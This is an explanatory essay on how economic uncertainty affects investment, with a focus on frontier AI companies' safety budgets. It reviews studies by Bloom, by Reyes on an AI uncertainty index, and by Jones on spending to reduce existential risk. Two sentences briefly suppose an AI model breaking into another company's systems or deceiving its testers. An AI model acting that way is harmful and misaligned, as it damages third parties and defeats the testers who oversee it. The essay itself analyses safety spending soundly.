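The surprises are whatever the equations fail to predict. To trace the effect of an uncertainty shock, an economist adds a surprise of 10 points to U, sets all other surprises to zero and runs the equations forward.

| Months after the shock | Uncertainty index | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
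| 0 | +10 | 0 |
| 1 | +5 | −2.0% |
| 2 | +2.5 | −2.2% |
| 3 | +1.3 | −1.8% |
| 4 | +0.6 | −1.3% |

Investment keeps falling for a month after uncertainty has started to fade, then recovers. Real studies use more variables and more past months.

Surprises in uncertainty and output often arrive together, which makes it hard to tell which caused the other. Suppose that in one month uncertainty rises by 10 points and output falls by 1%, and the equations predicted neither. An economist who assumes that uncertainty can affect output within the month, but not the reverse, will attribute the whole fall to uncertainty. One who assumes the opposite will conclude that the fall in output raised uncertainty. The data fit both accounts equally well, so the answer depends on an assumption about which variable moves first.

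### How large the effects are

Bloom applied this method to monthly American data from June 1962 to June 2008. He studied 17 events that made share volatility jump, including the Cuban missile crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the attacks of 11 September 2001. On average, these events temporarily doubled volatility. His equations have eight variables, including interest rates, wages, employment and industrial production. Share prices come first in the order, so that a fall in the market does not count as an effect of volatility.

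Industrial production fell by about 1% within four months of a jump in uncertainty. It began to rebound after seven months and later rose above its normal path. An unexpected rise in interest rates lowered production gradually over two to three years.

Bloom's explanation is that uncertainty makes the option to wait more valuable, which widens the gap between the thresholds for expanding and cutting back. In his model, companies stop hiring and investing until uncertainty fades, then make up for the delay. The pause also slows productivity growth, because efficient companies stop growing and inefficient ones stop shrinking. *Really Uncertain Business Cycles* (Bloom, Floetotto and colleagues, 2012) presents a later model in which national output falls and rebounds by around 3%.

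Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng found that uncertainty shocks are rarer but more important than share volatility had indicated. Their measure accounts for up to 29% of the unpredictable movement in industrial production, depending on how far ahead the forecast extends, while share volatility accounts for at most 7%. The effects also last longer than the brief drop and rebound that Bloom found.

*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) estimates the effects of an unexpected rise in policy uncertainty as large as the increase between 2005–06 and 2011–12. Investment falls by about 6%, industrial production by 1.1% and employment by 0.35%. Ahir and colleagues likewise conclude from the wider literature that uncertainty affects investment strongly but employment and consumption less. They expect a slowdown after 6 to 18 months, whereas Bloom's effect peaks after four months.

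### Cause or consequence

Uncertainty could be high in recessions because recessions cause it. A company whose sales collapse has to consider outcomes it used to ignore, such as bankruptcy. In *Uncertainty and Business Cycles* (2021), Sydney Ludvigson, Sai Ma and Serena Ng therefore drop the assumption that one variable always moves first. They keep only estimates that fit what is known about particular events, such as the stock-market crash of 1987 and the financial crisis of 2008.

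Ludvigson, Ma and Ng conclude in "Uncertainty and Business Cycles" that uncertainty about financial markets probably causes downturns, but that uncertainty about the rest of the economy is often a response to falling output. The large effects in the 2015 study by Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng may therefore partly reflect falling output raising uncertainty.

David Berger, Ian Dew-Becker and Stefano Giglio raise a different objection in *Uncertainty Shocks as Second-Moment News Shocks* (2020). They separate how much share prices have just moved from how much investors expect them to move later. Output falls after large movements in share prices, but it does not fall significantly when investors expect more volatility and prices have not yet moved unusually. Because most sudden large movements in share prices are falls, earlier studies may have attributed the effects of bad events to uncertainty.

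If Berger and his co-authors are right, a company that changes its safety budget after an AI model breaks into another company's systems is reacting more to the break-in itself than to greater uncertainty about the future.

Frontier AI companies may also cause some of the economic uncertainty they face. Munoz Henao and Sly (2026) estimate in *Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?* that growth in AI production has made American output 2.8% more volatile, because the industries that produce AI have unusually variable productivity. If AI investment falls when the economy is more volatile, the fall could therefore be a cause of the volatility, an effect of it, or both.

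### A newspaper index of AI uncertainty

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) tries to measure how uncertainty about AI affects the American economy. He published the paper in February and revised the results in an August policy brief, *Uncertainty*.

He starts with articles from 20 American, British and European news outlets that a news database has tagged as being about AI. An article counts if it contains at least one term each for AI, the economy and uncertainty. For each outlet, he calculates the share of the month's articles that count and divides it by how much that share usually varies, so that erratic outlets do not dominate. He then averages the outlets and scales the index to average 100 from 2016 to 2022.

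The index jumped when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when President Biden issued an order on AI that October, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It barely moved during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the usual measures of uncertainty rose sharply. Its correlations with those measures lie between −0.2 and 0.2, which Reyes takes as a sign that AI uncertainty is a separate kind.

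The index goes into a vector autoregression with five other American variables: share prices, hourly wages, weekly hours, private employment and industrial production. The data cover the 112 months from January 2016 to April 2025.

News about AI often makes people more uncertain and more optimistic at the same time. A powerful new model might raise expected profits while leaving investors less sure who will earn them. To remove the optimism, Reyes builds a second index that counts articles about AI and the economy whether or not they mention uncertainty. He then estimates how closely the two move together:

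AI uncertainty index = 4.68 + 0.93 · AI news index + remainder

The remainder is positive in months when articles about AI and the economy mention uncertainty more than usual. Reyes uses it as an instrument, a variable that moves with the shock of interest but not with other shocks. If the remainder meets this definition, any link between it and unexpected changes in wages must come from AI uncertainty.

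### Three instruments, three sets of results

The February paper also uses a simpler instrument, which equals one in the 5% of months when the AI uncertainty index is highest and zero otherwise. The brief instead uses the remainder, but only in months with an independently dated AI event, such as a major model release or a new regulation. The table compares the effects of a typical AI uncertainty shock, one standard deviation in size.

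| Result | Highest 5% of months (February) | Remainder (February) | Remainder in event months (August) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share prices, first month | +0.6% | −1.1% | −0.3% |
| Wages, first month | About 0 | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| Hours, first month | Less than 0.1% lower | Nearly −0.2% | Nearly −0.2% |
| Employment | Brief small rise | −0.1%, not clearly different from zero | Near its usual level |
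| Industrial production | Slight, brief rise | −0.2%, then recovers | Slight fall, then recovers |
| Share of wage variance after two years | 2.5% | 27.8% | 21.8% |
| Share of hours variance after two years | 6.6% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Share of share-price variance after two years | 2.2% | 7.0% | 2.2% |

The variance shares measure how much of a variable's unpredictable movement the shock explains. In the brief, AI uncertainty explains 21.8% of the variance of errors in forecasting wages two years ahead, but only 1.9% for employment and 0.7% for industrial production. A shock can explain a large share of the variance and still have a small effect in dollars. A wage cut of 0.1% takes $1 a week from a worker who earns $1,000 a week.

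Wages stay low throughout the period the brief covers, while hours recover after about ten months. Reyes suggests that workers accept lower pay when they fear a machine could replace them, even if no employer has bought one. Employers who have paid to recruit and train staff also prefer to cut hours before jobs.

The results for wages and hours are fairly similar whichever version of the remainder Reyes uses. The result for share prices is fragile. Prices rise or fall depending on the instrument, and the fall in the brief is only about a quarter of the one in February. In February, prices also stayed below their usual level for three years, whereas in August they returned towards it. Reyes argues that the index mixes uncertainty with optimism in the months when it is highest, which would explain the rise. That is plausible, but the main result then depends on having removed the optimism correctly.

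It is also unclear how much the event rule excludes. The February paper lists selected AI events in 29 of the 112 months, including 21 of the 30 months starting with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If the brief used a similar list, the rule dropped only a minority of the months when the remainder moved a lot. A fairly small change in the data would then have produced the large change in the share-price estimate.

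Reyes is still revising the study. In the February abstract, he reported "smaller and less persistent effects" on employment and output, but in the abstract on his website by May, he described both as "largely unaffected". He presented the study again at a seminar on 26 August. The latest version builds the instrument only from positive movements in the remainder. The direction of the effects has not changed, but their sizes are still provisional.

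### What the index may really measure

General coverage of AI and the economy explains 99% of the movement in the AI uncertainty index, so the estimates rest on the remaining 1%. For example, if newspapers print 100 articles about AI and the economy each month, and the number containing a word for uncertainty rises from its usual 80 to 84, the unexplained part of the index rises, even if the extra four articles only mention the "risk" of losing customers.

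The number of articles is also small. Before filtering by keyword, Reyes had 34,187 articles published since 1979. Even if all of them had appeared after 2015, that would be about 305 a month, or 15 per outlet. A month scores zero if no article passes all three filters, according to the notes to Reyes's *AI Uncertainty (AIU) Index*.

Some of the keywords are very broad. The terms for AI include "amazon", "apple", "google" and "meta", which make the AI filter easy to pass. This is less of a problem because the database had already tagged every article as being about AI. The terms for uncertainty include "risk", which often refers to a bad outcome instead of a wide range of outcomes. For example, "AI puts jobs at risk" is mainly bad news about the expected outcome. An alternative list in the paper's appendix adds "fear", "worry" and "concern", which have the same problem.

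Subtracting general AI coverage doesn't remove the effect of changes in tone, because the AI news index counts articles without recording whether they are hopeful or gloomy. If journalists write the same number of articles but become gloomier, the index stays the same and the remainder rises. Reyes describes the shock as capturing "adverse assessments" of matters such as job losses and regulation. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from worse expectations rather than greater uncertainty.

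DeepSeek's release in January 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of lower expected profits. It produced the largest surprise in the index, and investors sold shares in Nvidia and other American technology companies. A cheaper rival makes those companies' future less certain, but it also lowers the profits they can expect. The fall in their share prices does not show which worried investors more.

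*AI news shocks and the macroeconomy* (2025) uses British patents to identify good news about future AI technology, and finds that wages rise and unemployment falls afterwards. If good news raises wages, bad news might lower them without any change in uncertainty. The fall in wages that Reyes reports could therefore come from bad news or from uncertainty.

The low correlation with other uncertainty measures is ambiguous too. The index may capture a separate kind of uncertainty, or it may mostly reflect how much newspapers write about AI. Surveying companies about the range of effects they expect from AI would help distinguish these explanations.

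### How precise the estimates are

The paper and the brief show 68% bands around the estimates for AI uncertainty. If the true effect were zero, such a band would exclude zero about one time in three. A 95% band would be roughly twice as wide. The February paper shows 90% bands only for the older measures of uncertainty it uses for comparison.

The paper's own tests of the instrument provide another check. In this method, the estimated immediate response of each variable, such as wages, is proportional to the covariance between the instrument and the surprise in that variable, so it is zero if the two are uncorrelated. The paper reports t-statistics for these links, and economists usually look for an absolute value of about 2 or more.

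| Variable | t-statistic for its link with the remainder |
| --- | --- |
| AI uncertainty index | 3.2 |
| Hours | −2.2 |
| Share prices | −1.4 |
| Industrial production | −0.5 |
| Wages | −0.3 |
| Employment | −0.3 |

Reyes interprets the weak links as evidence that the instrument affects only AI uncertainty. But because the links are weak, only the immediate fall in hours is clearly different from zero in the February version. The instrument's F-statistic is 10.3, barely above the conventional minimum of 10 for a strong instrument.

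Reyes shows that the results do not depend on a few extreme months. The responses look similar when he leaves out the three or the seven months with the largest surprises in the index. They also hold when he changes the number of past months in the equations.

Those checks cannot rule out the effects of other events in the same years. The remainder was fairly stable until late 2022, so most of the useful variation comes from the 30 months after that. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply and wage growth was slowing after the pandemic, yet the equations include neither interest rates nor inflation. If newspapers happened to write more about AI risks while high interest rates were holding down pay, the method could attribute some of the slowdown in wage growth to AI.

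### From the whole economy to a safety budget

Reyes's six variables do not include business investment, research or safety spending. He writes that the effect of AI uncertainty is "not mainly about firms postponing costly hiring or investment". Employment hardly changes in his results, which supports the claim about hiring, but without an investment variable he cannot test the claim about investment. In the study of policy uncertainty by Baker and his co-authors, investment fell by about 6% and employment by only 0.35%, so investment can fall noticeably while employment stays nearly steady.

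The index also leaves out much of what matters for safety. ESCoE, the research centre that published the study, says on its *AI Uncertainty Index* page that the index tracks uncertainty about AI's potential economic effects. It includes uncertainty about whether a model deceives its testers only if journalists connect it with jobs, growth or another economic term. A company could therefore become much less sure how dangerous its models are without the index changing.

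Reyes's results for individual industries are more relevant to AI companies. Employment falls most in the information industry, which includes software publishers, although the effect on the whole economy is small. The February paper puts the industry's decline at about 0.5%, which would be one job on a safety team of 200. The estimate also covers film studios and telephone companies, and it doesn't show which jobs companies cut.

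The fall in share prices also seems too small to affect safety budgets by making it more expensive to raise money. If prices had been 0.3% to 1.1% lower when Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares, it would have raised $0.2 billion to $0.9 billion less. It already held more than $110 billion in cash. Shares in AI companies may react more than the market as a whole, but even a fall five times as large would have left Anthropic with ample money for safety work.

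Bloom's results suggest more about when companies spend than about how much they spend in a year. Suppose a company spends $10 million a month on building new safeguards. After a shock, it stops for four months, then doubles its spending for the next four to catch up. It still spends $120 million over the year. But if it releases a new model at the end of the fourth month, $40 million of the work is missing when customers start using it. A rebound mostly makes up for a pause in a factory, but in safety work the harm can happen before spending recovers.

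That pattern requires uncertainty to fade. Reyes argues that uncertainty about AI accumulates because each advance raises new questions, whereas an election or a regulatory ruling resolves the uncertainty around it. If companies understand this, AI uncertainty should delay safety spending less than the shocks Bloom studied delayed investment. If they keep expecting an answer soon, safety spending may never rebound.

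A more relevant study would replace industrial production with business spending on research, which American statisticians estimate every quarter. But Reyes's period contains only 37 full quarters, too few for reliable estimates with six variables. The national figures also combine research by car makers, drug companies and software firms, so even a clear fall in spending after an AI uncertainty shock would not show whether frontier AI companies had cut safety work, capability research or neither.

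## Why the economy's response is not one company's response

Even a perfect estimate of how the whole economy reacts to uncertainty would not show how a single AI company reacts. Companies affect one another through competition, prices and shared knowledge. Total spending can therefore fall even when most companies change nothing, or hold steady while several make deep cuts.

### Whose uncertainty it is

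Suppose a company must decide today whether to spend 100 on a new product that is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. If the uncertainty is about this product alone, the company keeps the whole 180 in the good case. If the uncertainty is about the entire market, rivals enter in the good case and push the value down to, say, 120. In the bad case, rivals already in the market don't leave, which would have raised the value, because they can't get back the money they have spent.

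| Possible value before rivals react | What the uncertainty is about | Value after rivals react | Average | Does the company invest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 or 100 | Either | 120 or 100 | 110 | Yes |
| 180 or 40 | This product | 180 or 40 | 110 | Yes |
| 180 or 40 | The whole market | 120 or 40 | 80 | No |

The company has to decide immediately, so the option to wait has no effect here. A wider spread lowers the average only because of competition.

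Caballero and Pindyck (1996), in *Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution*, model an industry of many small companies, each of which pays an unrecoverable cost, F, to enter. New companies enter whenever revenue per unit of capital, B, reaches a ceiling, U, and their arrival stops B from rising further. Nothing stops it from falling, so a company that enters at the ceiling expects lower revenue afterwards. The ceiling settles where

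F = E[ ∫ B(t) · e^(−(δ + γ)t) dt ], starting from B(0) = U

Here δ is the discount rate and γ is the rate at which units of capital fail. When demand for the industry's product becomes more variable, revenue is likely to fall further below the ceiling, so companies require a higher U before they enter.

Firm-specific uncertainty leaves U unchanged. An entrant may turn out more or less productive than its rivals, but neither outcome attracts new competitors. In the earlier two-year example, a company's uncertainty about its own programme made it wait, because it would learn the answer within a year whatever it did. In this model, a company can't learn how productive it will be while it stays out.

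Using data on American manufacturing from 1958 to 1986, Caballero and Pindyck estimate that doubling industry-wide uncertainty raises the return companies require by about 20%, for example from 30% to 36%. That is less than McDonald and Siegel's formula predicts for a single project. Caballero and Pindyck call their estimate suggestive, because a more variable series reaches higher peaks even if the model is wrong. They also note that firm-specific uncertainty can encourage entry if companies can recover part of a failed project's value by scrapping it, because that limits their losses without limiting their gains.

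A small number of large companies develop frontier AI, and few newcomers can afford the compute. But open-weight models that trail the leaders by a few months limit how long a leader can charge high prices. Uncertainty about the whole AI market may therefore discourage capability research more than uncertainty about one model does.

Competition can't reduce the value of prevented harm in the same way, because prevented harm has no market price. But other companies' research could have a similar effect. If a danger proves serious, every company studies it, so one company's findings add less to what the others publish. If the danger proves mild, the company has paid for research that nobody needed. No known study has tested this idea.

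For most companies, economy-wide uncertainty is a small part of the total. Bachmann and Bayer (2012), in *‘Wait-and-See’ Business Cycles?*, a preprint that appeared in a journal the next year, used the accounts of about 33,000 German companies a year from 1973 to 1998. The standard deviation of unexpected changes in a company's own productivity was about 9.05%, compared with 1.21% for the productivity of the economy. Standard deviations combine through their squares, so a company's total uncertainty was

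√(9.05² + 1.21²) = 9.13%

Doubling the economy-wide part of a typical German company's uncertainty raises the total to only 9.37%, so the company had little reason to react. Frontier AI companies have more of their uncertainties in common, including how dangerous advanced models are and how governments will regulate them. If a company's shared and private uncertainties are equally large, doubling the shared part raises its total uncertainty by 58%.

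### Interest rates, wages and prices

General equilibrium is the outcome after prices, wages, interest rates and other companies have all adjusted to one another. These adjustments can offset the caution of individual companies.

Suppose 100 companies each plan to invest $10 million, and 20 of them become so uncertain that they invest nothing. Those 20 no longer need to borrow, so interest rates fall. For every percentage point that rates fall, each of the other 80 companies invests $1 million more, and savers together lend $80 million less. Rates then settle 1.25 points lower.

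| Investment | Before | If interest rates stay the same | After interest rates fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the 20 uncertain companies | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Each of the other 80 | $10 million | $10 million | $11.25 million |
| All 100 together | $1,000 million | $800 million | $900 million |

The 20 uncertain companies cut their investment by 100%, while total investment falls by 10%. An economist who saw only the total would badly underestimate how strongly those companies reacted.

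Khan and Thomas (2008), in *Idiosyncratic Shocks and the Role of Nonconvexities in Plant and Aggregate Investment*, describe a well-known example of such an offset. Plants in their model invest in bursts because each change carries a fixed cost, but the bursts hardly affect national investment once wages and interest rates adjust. The shocks in their model are to productivity, not uncertainty. Winberry (2021), in *Lumpy Investment, Business Cycles, and Stimulus Policy*, argues that results like theirs depend on interest rates that don't behave like real ones. In a model that matches actual rates, total investment responds more strongly to shocks in expansions, when more companies are close to starting a project. Winberry also calculates that an investment subsidy is five times as cost-effective if it goes to companies close to investing. A subsidy for safety work might also achieve most at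 companies that have nearly decided to fund the work themselves.

Bachmann and Bayer apply a similar model to uncertainty. In their model, companies wait to invest when their own risk rises, and national investment drops and then rebounds. Yet these shocks on their own produce only about 2% of the variance of national output. The effect is just as small when wages and interest rates stay fixed, so price adjustments don't explain it.

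A likelier reason is that the average company's risk doesn't change much, typically by only 4.7% of its usual level. If investment falls by 18% when uncertainty about a company doubles, as in the study by Alfaro, Bloom and Lin, a 4.7% rise in uncertainty lowers investment by about 1%. A company can therefore cut investment a lot when uncertainty about it doubles, even though national output barely reacts to uncertainty.

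Larger jumps in uncertainty can reduce output across the whole economy. In *Really Uncertain Business Cycles*, by Bloom and his co-authors, wages and interest rates also adjust, yet output still falls by around 3% when uncertainty jumps from its low level to a much higher one. Bachmann and Bayer instead use the smaller, more frequent changes in their German data, and find a noticeable effect on output only when they make those changes four times as large.

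In Bachmann and Bayer's data, rises in risk account for roughly a third of the longer-run movement in German output, investment and hours worked, far more than companies' waiting can explain. But higher risk also tends to come before lower productivity. When Bachmann and Bayer ran a version of the model in which "risk" only predicted productivity and companies' actual risk never changed, the economy responded in much the same way, so most of the apparent response to uncertainty was a response to bad news about average productivity.

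Prices can also amplify caution if they adjust slowly. In *Uncertainty Shocks in a Model of Effective Demand*, Basu and Bundick (2017) observe that output, consumption, investment and hours all fall after an uncertainty shock, which standard models with flexible prices can't reproduce. Suppose households spend 70 and companies invest 30, so output is 100. Uncertain households then save 2 more, and their spending falls to 68. If prices and interest rates adjust fully, cheaper borrowing can raise investment to 32 and keep output at 100. If prices adjust slowly, companies may sell less and cut investment to 29, and output would fall to 97.

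Central banks normally soften such a fall by lowering interest rates. Basu and Bundick find that the fall is worse when rates are already at zero and can't go lower.

When uncertain households buy less, a company that loses orders expects less revenue and may cut its safety budget, even if it is no less sure about its own prospects. A shock to average demand can also create uncertainty at individual companies. In Vilán's *Demand Shocks and Endogenous Uncertainty*, a change in consumer credit alters both the average demand that companies face and how widely their sales differ.

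Uncertainty about AI also affects safety spending through financial markets. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that uncertainty about future AI booms raises the extra return investors demand for holding shares by about 3 percentage points. A programme that prevents harm worth 150 in five years' time is worth 112 today at a required return of 6%, but only 97 at 9%. If the programme costs 100, a company that applies the higher rate rejects it. That would probably be a mistake, because the higher return compensates investors for the risk of AI shares, and the harm a safety programme prevents need not rise and fall with share prices.

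If every developer cut back on AI, safety work could also become cheaper. If the price of new computing contracts fell by 10% as a result, a company that reduced its safety compute budget from $60 million to $57 million would still get about 6% more computing power. If only that company cut back, the price would hardly change, and the company would get 5% less computing power.

### A few companies do not average out

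Spending on AI infrastructure is large enough to affect national statistics. Wachter and Wachter report that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made $381 billion in capital investments in 2025 and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure equals about 14% of private fixed investment in the United States, although some of the money goes abroad.

Safety work is too small to show up in the national figures that economists watch. By the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic's safety compute cost $300 million in half a year, about 0.01% of American private investment over the same period, so stopping all of it would not have noticeably changed those figures.

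In a large economy, the effects of unrelated decisions mostly cancel out, but four companies are too few for that. Suppose news about each company causes its safety budget to vary with a standard deviation of 20%. The table shows how much total safety spending then varies.

| Who does the safety work | If each company gets separate news | If all get the same news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 companies of equal size | 0.6% | 20% |
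| Four companies of equal size | 10% | 20% |
| One company does 70%, three others 10% each | 14% | 20% |

Each company's true share of safety work is unknown. Glass.ai estimated, in a disputed count, that Anthropic employed about a third of the combined safety staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. If that is roughly right, a problem specific to Anthropic, such as a lawsuit or a failed product, would noticeably change the amount of safety work in the field.

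Average spending can also differ from what any company actually spends. In the earlier computer-security example, uncertainty about where an attack would come cut advance spending from $10 million to nothing at a company facing the smaller loss, but raised it from $10 million to $50 million at one facing the larger loss. With one company of each kind, average spending rises from $10 million to $25 million. A regulator who concluded from this average that uncertainty improves security would overlook the company that now spends nothing in advance.

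### Safety work that protects other companies

Any company can use published safety research. Suppose company A spends $60 million on such research, company B spends $40 million, and B wants the total to be $100 million. If A becomes uncertain and cuts its spending to $40 million, B raises its own to $60 million, and the total stays at $100 million. Governments and donors can also make up for a company's cuts. Conversely, a company may spend less on research that a donor has begun to fund.

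Other companies can't fill a gap in the safeguards on A's own models. If thieves steal A's model weights and use them to attack hospitals, B's security does not protect the patients, however good it is. B may even have less reason to spend on safety if it expects an accident at A to bring harsh regulation on everyone, whatever B does. A cut in one company's security is therefore more likely to lower everyone's protection than an equal cut in its published research.

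Uncertainty can undermine shared safety work even when no company can gain by waiting. Suppose four companies can prevent a disaster that would cost each of them $300 million only if their combined spending on safety research reaches some minimum. Spending less achieves nothing, and all four must decide at the same time.

If everyone knows that the minimum is $400 million, each company has good reason to pay $100 million, provided it trusts the others to pay too. If the minimum could be anything from $0 to $800 million, with each amount equally likely, an extra $1 million lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 in 800. The table compares this range with a narrower one around the same average.

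| Possible minimum | Value of an extra dollar to the company that spends it | Value to all four companies | What a company that counts only its own loss does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $350–450 million | $3.00 | $12.00 | Pays its share if it trusts the others |
| $0–800 million | $0.38 | $1.50 | Pays nothing |

The values in the first row apply once total spending reaches $350 million. In the second row, all four companies would be better off if each paid $200 million, but each does best by letting the others pay. A company pays only if it counts at least 56% of the others' losses as its own.

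Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, doesn't change what companies spend on safety if they don't mind risk. If a disaster is equally likely to cost each company $100 million or $500 million, the average loss is $300 million, and these companies spend as much as they would to avoid a certain loss of that size.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested both kinds of uncertainty with groups of players who could pay into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups almost always cooperated when they knew the threshold, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold. *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) varied the range of possible thresholds and found a dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups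 often avoided the loss, and wide ranges, where they almost never did.

AI companies don't know how much safety work is enough, so their situation resembles the harder version of the experiment. The 2014 result suggests that slightly better estimates may achieve little, but estimates good enough to take companies across the dividing line could change their behaviour sharply. However, the players risked small sums in a laboratory, and real protection probably improves gradually instead of all at once. Each company would then get some return on its own spending, whatever the others did.

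*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the 2014 experiment along with older experiments on communication in coordination games. Talking should help most where each company is willing to pay for safety if the others do, as in the first row of the table. In the second row, a company gains by paying nothing even if it believes all its rivals' promises, so the companies would need an enforceable agreement.

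### When a smaller safety budget goes with lower risk

Uncertainty can reduce capability research along with safety work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in chips and research leads to automation and economic growth. In the basic version, a single imaginary planner knows how much computing power it takes to automate each share of human work. In an optional version, the planner is unsure which of several possible paths automation will follow. The paths start out the same, but only one leads to full automation, and the others level off earlier. The planner rules out the wrong paths by training larger models and seeing how much work they can do.

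Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce or delay AI investment, partly because the planner dislikes risk. But introducing it also lowers the expected payoff. If the planner was sure of automating 100% of work and now sees an even chance of reaching 100% or stopping at 60%, the average falls to 80%, which would be a reason to invest less even if the planner cared only about averages. Pausing would not resolve the uncertainty, because the planner learns only from larger training runs.

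The model is a weak guide to how any one company would respond, because it has no competing developers, wages or interest rates, and its planner cannot spend money on safety. It still shows why a safety budget is hard to judge on its own, since the same uncertainty can also reduce the activity that creates the danger.

The company described earlier spends $940 million on capability research and $60 million on safety. The third column of the table shows its risk, with the starting level set at 100, assuming that risk rises in proportion to capability research and halves whenever safety spending doubles. The last column is based instead on the assumption that all the danger comes from models customers already use, so cutting new research doesn't reduce it.

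| Capability and safety spending | Safety share | Risk if it comes from new research | Risk if it comes from existing models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $940 million and $60 million | 6.0% | 100 | 100 |
| $540 million and $50 million | 8.5% | 69 | 120 |
| $840 million and $50 million | 5.6% | 107 | 120 |
| $540 million and $60 million | 10.0% | 57 | 100 |

In the second row, risk from new research falls by almost a third despite the smaller safety budget. On this assumption, this risk falls whenever capability research is cut by a larger percentage than safety, which raises the safety share. The risk from existing models depends only on the amount spent on safety, so the same cut makes them more dangerous. A company that reduces its research in hard times therefore has a good reason to maintain monitoring and security for the models it already sells.

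The result also depends on how many companies are uncertain. If doubts about AI's profits spread across the industry, every developer may slow down, and the total danger from new models may fall. If only one company has doubts, it spends less on safety, and the total danger may barely fall because its rivals keep training.

### Moving between the two levels

The table lists conclusions a reader might draw about one company from national data, or about the economy or the field from one company.

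| Evidence | Inference | Valid? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **From economy to company** | | | |
| National investment falls after an uncertainty shock | Some companies invested less | Yes | The total can't fall unless part of it does |
| National investment falls by 6% | A given AI company cut its safety budget by about 6% | No | Companies react differently, and safety work is a different kind of spending |
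| National investment doesn't change | Uncertainty had no effect on any company | No | Lower interest rates may have led others to invest more |
| The economy shrinks when measured uncertainty rises | A company would spend less if only the spread of outcomes widened | No | The shock may also have lowered expected sales |
| **From company to economy** | | | |
| One company postpones a project because of uncertainty | National investment falls | No | The company may be too small to matter, and others may replace its spending |
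| Every company that does frontier safety work cuts it | Total safety work falls | Yes, unless governments or donors make up the difference | A few companies do most of the work |
| One company cuts its published safety research | Everyone is less safe | Not necessarily | Others can do the same research |
| One company cuts its safety budget | The danger from its models rises | Only if capability research and other sources of danger stay the same | It may have cut capability research by more |

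## Commitments that keep a safety budget steady

A company can protect its safety budget from uncertainty by committing to an amount in advance, but that amount may turn out to be wrong and hard to change. One way to judge this risk is to compare the amount with what someone who counted all the harm would spend.

### A benchmark that counts all the harm

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, answers this for a whole country in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). In his model, people divide their income between consumption and work that lowers the probability, δ, of an AI disaster that kills everyone. They value their own lives but not those of future generations. The best share of income to spend on prevention, s, satisfies

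s / (1 − s) = η · δ · v

Here η is the percentage by which δ falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption is $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. If δ is 1% and η is only 0.01, people should spend 1.8% of their income.

In the full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. At Jones's baseline values, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national output (GDP) would lower it to 0.75%. People should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk starts at 0.5%, they should spend 8.3%. By comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

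Jones also drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times and reports that the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the draws but zero in a third. When the starting risk could be as high as 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7%.

Each draw in the simulations gives the best amount to spend for people who know every input, so the simulations do not show how uncertainty itself affects spending. The table applies Jones's formula to people who must choose one amount before they know the inputs. The two possibilities in each pair are equally likely.

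| What is uncertain | Best yearly spending |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 15.8% of GDP |
| The starting risk is 0% or 2% | 15.8% of GDP |
| Spending can remove none of the risk or all of it | 15.8% of GDP |
| A year's GDP would remove 25% or 75% of the removable risk | 12.9% of GDP |

The benefit of every dollar is proportional to the starting risk and the removable share, so only their averages matter. In the last row, safety work is either so effective that the first dollars remove most of the removable risk, or so ineffective that further dollars add little, and both are reasons for a smaller budget. People who count all the harm and have to decide at once should therefore not spend less because they are unsure how large the risk is, but they may spend less because they don't know how quickly safety work reduces it.

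The main objection is that these figures assume a level of effectiveness nobody has measured. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent at the baseline prevents about $3 of expected harm. If safety work were a fifth as effective, that dollar would prevent 60 cents of harm, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Danial Lashkari, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that it is unclear what the money would buy. Most proposals for reducing the risk also change how fast AI develops, so a country can't choose its safety spending separately from that speed. Lashkari puts American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, which makes spending 15.8% on safety alone hard to imagine.

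Even 1% of GDP would be about $300 billion a year. By the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic's safety compute costs about $600 million a year. The comparison is loose, because Jones's figure covers everybody's spending and the Anthropic estimate covers only one company's compute. But in the studies of ordinary investment, spending fell by only 9% to 18% when uncertainty doubled. If Jones is roughly right, protecting safety budgets from uncertainty would close very little of the gap.

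### Fixed compute shares

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has proposed minimum shares of compute for particular uses. In its example, as Gan (2026) describes it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company would use at least 70% of its compute for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

A fixed share of compute for safety means the company can't hold that compute back until it knows more. It also protects safety research from a shortage of cash. However, one company's fixed share doesn't slow its rivals, and the amount of safety compute still falls if total compute falls.

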